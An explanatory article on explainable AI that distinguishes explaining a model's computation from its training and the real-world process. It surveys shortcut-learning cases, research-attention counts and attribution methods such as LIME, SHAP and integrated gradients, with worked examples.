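# How explanation methods for machine learning models account for the processes behind predictions

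## What does it mean to explain the process behind a prediction?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods that show people how or why a machine learning model produced its output. A machine learning model is a program that turns information about a case into a prediction, using numbers that a training procedure has set from past examples. Interest in explaining such programs goes back at least to the 1990s, or to the 1970s if rule-based expert systems are counted. The field still has no settled vocabulary. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) lists 17 common terms, from "transparency" to "sensemaking", that researchers often use interchangeably without defining them.

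Suppose a hospital wants a model to help spot pneumonia and gathers the records of several thousand past patients. Each record holds a few input variables (whether the chest X-ray shows a cloudy patch, whether the patient had a fever, whether staff used a portable scanner) and the diagnosis that doctors eventually reached. The training procedure starts with arbitrary numbers inside the model, compares the model's outputs with the recorded diagnoses, and adjusts the numbers until few mismatches remain. The finished model takes a new patient's record and returns a prediction, either "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". To measure accuracy, the developers keep some records out of training as a test set, run the model on them, and calculate the share of correct answers.

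### Three processes behind one prediction

In this example, "the process" could mean the computation, the training process or the real-world process. The computation is the series of steps inside the finished model that turns one patient's record into an answer. The training process is the procedure that set the model's numbers, including the choice of records and the random starting point. The real-world process is the disease, in which an infection fills part of the lung with fluid that shows up as a cloudy patch.

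Most XAI methods aim to explain the model's computation. Some score how much each input variable contributed to a prediction. Others go further into the computation by tracing the steps inside a neural network (a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units). Records of where the data came from and how the developers used it explain the training process. Explaining pneumonia itself requires evidence about patients, and a model can at best indicate where to look for it.

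Official definitions do not always distinguish between these. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines "process" to include a system's procedures, design and workflow, along with its documentation and data. By that definition, a hospital could fully explain its system's process without telling a patient why the model flagged their X-ray.

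Statisticians have long worried about the gap between a model and the world. Breiman (2001) warned in *Statistical Modeling* that when analysts fit a model to data, their conclusions are about the model's mechanism, not nature's. The gap can remain even when the model has exactly the right form, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show with a simulated epidemic in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The epidemic follows a standard model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so analysts can learn only that difference from the early counts.

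An illness with β = 0.5 and D = 5 grows at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per day, and so does one with β = 1.3 and D = 1, since 1.3 − 1 = 0.3. Both fit the early data equally well. But under the model's equations, the five-day illness will peak with about 23% of the population infected at once, and the one-day illness with about 3%. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

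### Equal accuracy, different computations

The same thing happens with two very simple versions of the pneumonia model. The patch model predicts pneumonia whenever the X-ray shows a cloudy patch, and the scanner model predicts it whenever staff used a portable scanner. At this hospital, staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to walk. The test set has 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without. A second hospital has the same mix of patients but uses portable scanners for half of them, whether or not they are ill.

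| | Correct among 100 with pneumonia | Correct among 100 without | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch model, first hospital | 90 | 90 | 90% |
| Scanner model, first hospital | 90 | 90 | 90% |
| Patch model, second hospital | 90 | 90 | 90% |
| Scanner model, second hospital | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Accuracy at the first hospital gives no reason to prefer either model. If both models err on the same 20 patients, their outputs are identical across the whole test set. To tell them apart, one would then have to examine their computations, or deliberately change an input and compare the resulting outputs.

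Breiman called this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one event. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five for a linear equation, and many of the resulting equations generally come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman sketches three such equations, which use 14 different variables between them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting values and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

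Later work made the idea exact. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss (a measure of prediction error) lies within a relative tolerance ε of the best loss observed. If the best loss is 0.100 and ε is 0.05, the set includes every model with a loss of up to 0.105. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reports that researchers can now enumerate or compactly represent the set for some kinds of model, including decision trees. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) examines the question in driving scenes. According to the summary in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), explanations of the same predictions differed clearly between models with similar validation performance. Such a disagreement need not mean that an explanation is wrong, since each may be right about its own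 model.

Knowing how a model was trained is also not enough to explain how it makes predictions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The team also tested ten eye-disease models that differed only in their random starting numbers at the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Because the models in each group responded differently to the same images, they must have been carrying out different computations, even though they were trained in nearly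 the same way.

The scanner model is invented, but similar models have been trained on real hospital data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

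The hospital was a strong predictor of the pneumonia label. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried that label, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified which of the two hospital systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how unequal the two pneumonia rates were. A tenfold gap raised scores on internal test data but not on data from Indiana. This is good but indirect evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, and the team could not rule out other differences between the sites. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports an even larger drop, with models losing half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

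The model with higher test accuracy can be the worse one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the raw posts and scored 94.0% on the test set. The other was trained on posts with many misleading words removed and scored 88.6%. On a new set of web pages about religion, the raw-post classifier scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%. An explanation of a single prediction showed why the raw-post classifier did worse. It relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism group.

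### The husky and wolf experiment

The same paper contains the best-known demonstration in the field, which writers often retell wrongly. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to test whether explanations help people notice that a model works for a bad reason. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

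The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky on snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the paper's new method, which marked the patches of each image that counted most towards the prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

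| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

In their retelling in *Explainable AI*, Khan, Nayebpour and colleagues (2022) say the wolf detector "had perfect accuracy" and turned out to depend on snow. But the students saw it get two of ten pictures wrong, and the experimenters had deliberately put the snow there. The experiment is therefore evidence that explanations help trained people recognise a planted flaw, but it gives no estimate of how often real models have such hidden flaws or how often an explanation would reveal them. It was also small and had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. Both mistakes also suggested that snow was the cause, which is presumably why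 12 students had thought of it before seeing the explanations.

### Kinds of explanation

LIME gives local explanations, which cover a single prediction or a small group of them. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs. For example, a scoring rule for pneumonia might give two points for a cloudy patch on an X-ray, one for fever and one for rapid breathing, and flag anyone with two points or more. The rule itself is the global explanation, and the patch has the most weight in it. For a patient with a clear X-ray, a fever and rapid breathing, the local explanation includes the fever and the breathing but not the patch. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that what matters most to a model overall may not matter for a particular case, and vice versa.

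The scoring rule is also an interpretable model, since a person can read its computation and work through a case by hand. Phillips and colleagues put decision trees (branching series of questions) and regression equations in this class. A black-box model is one whose computation people cannot follow by reading it, either because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated. Sokol and Flach object to treating interpretability as a yes-or-no property. How much a reader can follow depends on the reader's background, and a decision tree with five questions is easier to follow than one with five thousand.

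People usually explain a black-box model with a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training, often with separate software. This software may not need access to the inside of the model. It can work by sending in inputs and recording the outputs, which makes it easy to apply to almost any model. But because the explanation is separate from the model, it can differ from the model it describes.

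### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the model's actual computation, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. An explanation of the wolf classifier that highlighted the animal's ears and muzzle would be plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier relies on snow. Highlighting the snow would be faithful, even though snow seems an absurd way to recognise wolves.

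Both properties are separate from the accuracy of the prediction. Phillips and colleagues distinguish "decision accuracy", whether the system's answer is right, from "explanation accuracy", whether the explanation correctly describes how the system reached that answer. The explanation for a diagnosis can be true or false whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

Some methods favour plausibility by design. Developers can train a text generator on human-written explanations and have it write a paragraph for each prediction. The paragraphs will read well, but nothing in that training ties them to the computation of the model they are meant to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst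 outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Usefulness does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had used. Jacovi and Goldberg would also exclude human judgment from tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. They want researchers to hold models described as "inherently interpretable" to the same standard as post-hoc methods, because that description also needs to be verified.

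It is probably unrealistic to expect complete faithfulness. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so it will depart from the computation for some inputs, and critics can always find such an input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary by task and by region of inputs. A method could be faithful enough for judging whether film reviews are positive but not for question answering, or faithful for one group of similar patients but misleading for another.

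## How much research attention goes to accuracy, and how much to explanation?

Nearly all influential machine learning papers present accuracy as a goal, while only a few per cent of papers at the main conferences are primarily about explanation. The two figures come from separate counts of different papers under different rules, so their ratio would mean little.

### Accuracy as a stated value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every property the paper presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values. "Performance", which includes accuracy and beating the best earlier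 result, appeared in 96 of the 100 papers.

An earlier tally of the same papers, in Birhane's thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), has lower figures for all the leading values.

| Value | Thesis | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 87% | 96% |
| Generalization | 79% | 89% |
| Building on past work | 79% | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 72% | 85% |
| Efficiency | 73% | 84% |
| Novelty | 63% | 77% |

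Part of the increase may come from merging related labels, since the published paper counts "accuracy" and "state-of-the-art" under performance. But quantitative evidence and novelty rose the most, and neither was merged with another label, so the team probably also marked more sentences the second time. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences, but only moderately on which values a whole paper contained (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed much more on which values were most common. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages, and performance comes first in both tallies.

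Explanation is not among the six leading values. Some of the papers aim at understanding, but Birhane and colleagues describe this as understanding for researchers, such as learning how initial training on general data affects a model's performance, which concerns the training process rather than the computation behind a model's predictions.

The papers consistently measured performance as the average correctness of individual predictions, weighted equally. Two models that compute their predictions differently can have the same average, as the patch and scanner models did at the first hospital. *Critical Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, a study of papers from recent high-profile conferences, likewise found that evaluations focus on a narrow range of predictive behaviour.

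Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, because such papers both reflect and shape what researchers in the field want. Their percentages therefore don't describe the average paper, and they cover nothing after 2019. The percentages also measure the number of papers rather than the amount of effort, so a paper that praises accuracy in a few words counts as much as one entirely about accuracy.

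Birhane and colleagues also trained simple text classifiers on the annotations of the 100 papers and ran them on NeurIPS papers going back to 1987. Mentions of performance gradually became more common over that time, though the team advises caution about this trend. The classifiers were poor at recognising most values but did better on performance, which authors tend to express in a small set of words.

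### Counting papers about explanation

In 2026, an open-source project used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, by their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and 657 of those as interpretability, which is 1.2% of all accepted papers. Safety papers grew from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 count does not yet include NeurIPS. Interpretability became the largest safety topic in 2023, overtaking research on models' resistance to deliberately misleading inputs.

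The figure of 657 leaves out much of the research on explanation. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and XAI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. A paper on a new way to explain a pneumonia classifier would most likely go into the class that includes XAI, so it would not be counted in the 657. That class also covers truthfulness and reliability, so its size would not give the number of XAI papers either.

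A different search of the same three conferences shows how large the undercount is. In *Position*, a paper calling for a change of priorities in XAI, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found 617 papers on explanation in only six conference editions, held between 2023 and 2025. They searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns, then used a language model to judge whether each paper was presented as primarily about explaining machine learning models.

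The three conferences accepted 15,524 papers in 2023 and 2024. Moshkovitz and colleagues searched five of the same six editions, but included ICLR 2025 instead of ICLR 2023. Based on the 2023 and 2024 total, roughly 4% of accepted papers were about explanation. The true share is probably a little lower, because the conferences have been growing and ICLR 2025 probably accepted more papers than ICLR 2023.

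They also applied their procedure to CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing.

| Papers searched | Papers about explanation | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026, interpretability within AI safety only | 657 | 55,794 | 1.2% |
| Six editions of the same conferences, 2023–2025 | 617 | about 15,500 | about 4% |
| CVPR 2025 | 79 | 2,871 | 2.8% |
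| ACL 2025 | 108 | 1,978 | 5.5% |

Even the last two rows depend on how strict the filter is. Nearly all the detailed percentages that Moshkovitz and colleagues give are multiples of 1/26 for CVPR and 1/56 for ACL, which suggests that only 26 CVPR papers and 56 ACL papers passed the final stage of filtering. If only those papers were counted, the shares would be 0.9% for CVPR and 2.8% for ACL.

Counts that rely on search terms alone can instead be too high. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) covers interpretability in natural language processing (NLP), the study of computer methods for human language. Searches for phrases such as "NLP interpretability" returned 14,676 papers, but a language model judged 2,009 of them, about 14%, to be relevant. One author checked a random sample of 100 papers by hand and found that 96% of those the model had called relevant were relevant. Estimates of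 a field's share can therefore differ several-fold depending on whether the search results are checked for relevance.

Explanation research does fairly well on another measure of attention, citations. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) compares groups of language-processing papers by the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another, so 50% means no difference. Among 2023 papers at ACL and EMNLP, a similar conference, a paper on interpretability and analysis had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than one on machine translation. This modest advantage suggests that other researchers do not ignore the work. Papers on large language models and on model efficiency cited interpretability and analysis papers especially often. But the category is broad, and it can include papers that analyse a model's general behaviour without explaining any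 single prediction.

### What the explanation papers contain

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers. The questions concerned what the papers claimed to do, not whether they did it well.

| The paper claims to | Average share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Show a concrete practical effect, such as finding errors in a model | 76% |
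| Compare its results with existing methods | 74% |
| Test the faithfulness of explanations | 56% |
| Be primarily about mathematical theory | 20% |
| Propose a new way to measure explanations | 17% |
| Define explainability or interpretability formally | 11% |
| Include a study with human users | 11% |

These figures are averages over the six conference editions, weighted equally regardless of how many papers each contributed. As a check, the team answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand and agreed with the model on 22. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. That is good enough to distinguish 77% from 11%, but not 17% from 11%.

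While 56% of the papers report testing faithfulness, only 11% formally define what they are trying to achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that the available tests check different things, so the same method can pass one and fail another. Without a definition, it is hard to say which result matters. In addition, 76% of the papers report practical effects but only 11% report user studies, so researchers demonstrated most of these effects without involving users, for example by improving a model's accuracy.

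By their own description, about half the papers were mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanations of black-box models. Images were the most common application, at 46%, followed by language at 26%. Fewer than 1% of the papers dealt with speech.

The most common topic was concept-based explanation, at 31%, which describes a prediction in terms of ideas that people recognise, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra, instead of single pixels. This category includes sparse autoencoders, which are tools that separate a neural network's activations into features. Mechanistic interpretability, which traces the steps inside a network, came second at 19%, just ahead of attribution at 18%. Data attribution, which links a prediction to the training examples that influenced it, accounted for less than 3%. A paper could belong to more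 than one category.

Mechanistic interpretability's share of the explanation papers varied widely around its average, from 8% at ICML 2023 to 30% at ICLR 2025. If explanation papers made up roughly 4% of all accepted papers and a fifth of them were primarily about mechanistic interpretability, then fewer than one accepted paper in 100 was mainly about tracing a network's internal steps. This rough estimate excludes other ways of studying a model's computation, such as building models that people can read.

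### What people use

The same team surveyed 43 people with direct experience of explanation methods and asked each about a recent project. The main results cover 34 of them, because the other nine had used only interpretable models. Twenty-four of the 34 worked at universities and only six in industry, although Moshkovitz and colleagues call the group "researchers and practitioners".

Attribution was by far the most popular choice. The table sets the methods these people used beside the topics of the conference papers.

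| Kind of explanation | Conference papers | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 18% | 71% |
| Concept-based explanation | 31% | 29% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 12% |
| Data attribution | under 3% | 9% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. Papers were classified by their primary subject, whereas respondents could tick every method they had used or studied in a project. There were 34 respondents, so the 12% for mechanistic interpretability is four people. But the gap for attribution is too large for these differences to explain easily.

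A better explanation may be that older methods with ready-made software stay in use long after researchers have moved on to other topics. Eighteen respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. Conference authors, on the other hand, have good reason to offer something new. Novelty was one of the leading values in the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, and most of the 617 explanation papers propose a new method.

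Users of attribution do not agree on a standard method. The 24 respondents who used attribution named 16 different techniques. Eight of the 34 respondents said they had not known which method to choose, and nine said they had been unsure how to set a method's parameters.

The most common project goals were understanding patterns in data and increasing trust, with 20 respondents each. Eighteen wanted to find faults in a model or improve it, and only three mentioned complying with regulations.

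The survey also asked how people had checked that their explanations were correct.

| Check | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check, but expected it to be correct | 5 |
| Did not check, and were not sure | 3 |

The most common check mainly tests whether an explanation is plausible, since a doctor might reject one that accurately describes the scanner model. Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users.

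Most respondents were nevertheless satisfied. Fifteen said the methods had helped significantly, 11 said moderately, and one said not at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and that in earlier research some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The nine people who used only interpretable models were more satisfied, with seven reporting significant help. This fits the idea that a readable model removes the need to check a separate explanation, but nine volunteers are far too few to establish it.

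### Too many methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude from both surveys that XAI research has developed in the wrong order, because researchers produced methods before settling what an explanation should achieve and how to tell whether it does. This makes it hard for results to build on one another. They want conferences to give more credit for defining problems and designing evaluations. They exempt research into models' internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding, and they do not ask anyone to stop developing methods.

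One objection is that practice often comes before theory. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, improved for years before anyone could explain why it worked, and explanation methods might mature the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was clear from prediction scores on shared tests, but that explainable AI has no comparable measure.

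Their reply depends on whether explanation can have an equivalent of test accuracy. The surveys show that people disagree about how to evaluate explanations, but not that a common measure is impossible. More methods alone seem unlikely to produce one, since 77% of the papers already propose a new method and 15 of 34 users still cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not expect one benchmark to suit every purpose. They want researchers to find out, for each task, which automatic measures predict whether people do better with an explanation.

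### How often researchers test explanations with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for user studies in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they searched Scopus, a large database of research publications, and found 18,254 papers and preprints with XAI terms in the title or abstract. A second search narrowed these to 253 that also contained phrases about testing with people. Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 128 had tested explanations with people, 109 had not, and 16 were off topic. The 128 papers make up 0.7% of the original 18,254.

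The percentage is almost certainly too low, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. To reach the final set, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" followed closely by one from a list that included "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview", but not "study". A paper whose abstract described its human evaluation only as "a user study" would therefore count as having none.

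Suh and colleagues acknowledge that such searches are imprecise, but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Other counts are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of explanation papers at the three machine learning conferences, and in about 19% at CVPR and 20% at ACL, though the last two figures seem to rest on five and 11 papers. A review by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated explanations with users. These samples come from more selective venues than the Scopus search, which may explain part of the difference. Together, the counts suggest that a minority of XAI papers, perhaps 10 to 20% at leading conferences, test explanations with people.

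Suh and colleagues' stronger result is that 46% of the 237 on-topic papers they read contained no human evaluation of the explanations, even though all 237 used phrases about human testing. Some of the papers without one compared their output with labels people had supplied earlier, and others assumed that a method explainable by design needed no test.

The 128 papers with human evaluations also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students to test methods meant for doctors or pilots. Often, participants only had to say whether they found something explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was plainly bad. Their answers are at best evidence that an explanation is plausible.

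### Accuracy and explanation on one scale

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a common scale. It extends the approach of Birhane and colleagues to 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022 in 32 subfields of computer science. Two of the researchers labelled 1,032 sentences for ten values, including "performance" and "understanding". The team then built word lists to detect each value automatically. On a test set, the lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

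Subfields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalizability and novelty. This result agrees with the hand count of famous papers and comes from a far larger and less selective sample. But "understanding" in this scheme means understanding a phenomenon or grounding work in theory, so an abstract could score for it by explaining why a training procedure converges. None of the ten values is specifically about explaining predictions.

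The trends over time also show that one value can become more common without displacing another. In the AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common in abstracts between 2013 and 2022, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a sign that authors had started to state their values more clearly. In interdisciplinary subfields, such as computational biology, performance and understanding both became more common.

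The same overlap makes it misleading to compare the 96% for performance with the 4% for explanation. The first figure is the share of papers that praise performance, and the second is the share that are mainly about explanation. A paper that proposes a readable scoring rule for pneumonia and reports that it predicts as well as a neural network would count towards both. The 96% of conference papers that are not mainly about explanation include work on fairness, privacy and mathematical theory, so they are not all about accuracy.

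None of these counts measures how researchers divide their effort between making predictions accurate and explaining them. Measuring that would require the same readers to judge the same papers for both aims. They would also have to separate papers that examine a model's computation from papers that only mention explanation, or that rank a finished model's input variables without checking whether the ranking is faithful.

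## What do scores for input variables reveal about the computation?

An attribution is a score for how much one input variable contributed to one prediction. Attributions can show which inputs affected the prediction compared with a reference case. They reveal much less about how the model combined those inputs, because models that work in different ways can have identical scores.

### LIME

LIME, the method from the husky and wolf experiment, only needs to be able to run the model. To explain why a classifier put a newsgroup post in the atheism group, the software takes these steps:

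1. Describe the post as a list of words, each present (1) or absent (0). For a photograph, the units are patches of similar pixels, and an absent patch is greyed out.
2. Make several thousand copies of the post with random words deleted.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives for atheism.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original post and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
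5. Fit a linear equation that predicts the recorded probabilities from a small number of words. The coefficients of these words are the scores.

LIME looks for the equation g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all copies. Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, g(z′) is the equation's output for the same copy written as ones and zeros, and π(z) is the copy's weight. For posts similar to this one, a word with a coefficient of 0.2 adds about 20 percentage points to the probability of atheism.

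With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

No linear equation will match the classifier's output well if that output changes abruptly even among very similar posts, though the software can measure and report the mismatch. The choice of units can also rule out the right explanation. For example, a model might label photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express.

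### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In XAI, the players are the input variables and the proceeds are the model's output. Imagine that the variables arrive one at a time and that we note how much the output changes with each arrival. The change depends on which variables are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

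φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of variables without variable i. The number of variables is n, and v(S) is the output when only the variables in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this into SHAP. It showed that, within a broad class of additive scores, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output when the variables in S keep their actual values and the others vary. The scores therefore add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 15% when the average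 is 10%. The scores might be +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medications, which add up to the 5-point difference.

An exact calculation needs the output for every group of variables, and 30 variables form more than a billion groups. Most software therefore approximates. The general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, resembles LIME: it samples groups, replaces the absent variables with values from other cases, and fits a weighted linear equation. But its weights favour very small and very large groups, where the effect of a single variable is easiest to see. Even so, an accurate estimate can take thousands of model runs per prediction, as Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*

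### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Neural networks allow an approach that takes less computation. The gradient for an input variable is the rate at which the output changes when that variable changes by a tiny amount, and software can calculate it for all variables at once. But the gradient can be zero for a variable that matters. If a patient's predicted risk has levelled off near its maximum, a slightly lower fever will not change it, although having no fever might.

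Integrated gradients address this by starting from a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, and moving in a straight line to the actual input x. The score for variable j is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, the software adds up the gradients at a limited number of points, perhaps 20. The scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

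Grad-CAM produces heat maps for image networks. The later layers of such a network hold coarse grids, each recording where in the image a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the score for a class, such as "pneumonia", with respect to every grid cell. It averages the gradients within each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image.

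Grad-CAM uses activations from inside the network, but it shows only which part of an image influenced the prediction. A bright area over the lung could mean that the network responded to cloudy tissue or to a tube that doctors placed there. Its maps are also coarse, and if an image contains several similar objects, they may highlight only one.

### Same scores, different computations

Suppose a pneumonia model has two input variables, a cloudy patch on the X-ray and a fever, each either present (1) or absent (0). An AND model flags patients who have both, and an OR model flags patients who have at least one. An XOR model flags patients who have exactly one, which is medically unrealistic but useful as a test case. The patient in this example has both signs (1,1), and the baseline is a person with neither (0,0).

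Two variables can arrive in only two orders. In the AND model, the patch raises the output from 0 to 1 only if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. In the OR model, the patch raises the output only if it arrives first, so its value is again 1/2. The fever gets the same scores by symmetry. In the XOR model, each variable adds 1 if it arrives first and subtracts 1 if it arrives second, so both score 0 even though removing either one would change the prediction.

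Integrated gradients give the same results. For variables a and b, smooth versions of the three models are ab, a + b − ab and a + b − 2ab. Along the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), both variables equal α, so the gradients with respect to a are α, 1 − α and 1 − 2α. Their averages are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

A doctor who saw scores of 1/2 and 1/2 could not tell what would happen if the fever went away. The AND model would withdraw its warning, and the OR model would not. To separate the two, one can calculate the interaction between the variables:

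f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

This is the effect of the patch when there is a fever, minus its effect when there is none. For AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, because each sign has an effect only when the other is present. For OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either sign makes the other unnecessary.

| Model | Output at (1,1) | Shapley values | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients at (1,1) | Interaction |
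|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −2 |

Plain gradients also tell the three models apart here, but they make it look as if the OR model used neither variable.

### The cost of interaction scores

Several methods measure interactions beyond the case of two yes-or-no variables. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the Shapley–Taylor index, which scores groups of variables up to a chosen size, and Integrated Hessians, a gradient-based counterpart. The difficulty is the number of groups, since a model with 100 input variables has 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five.

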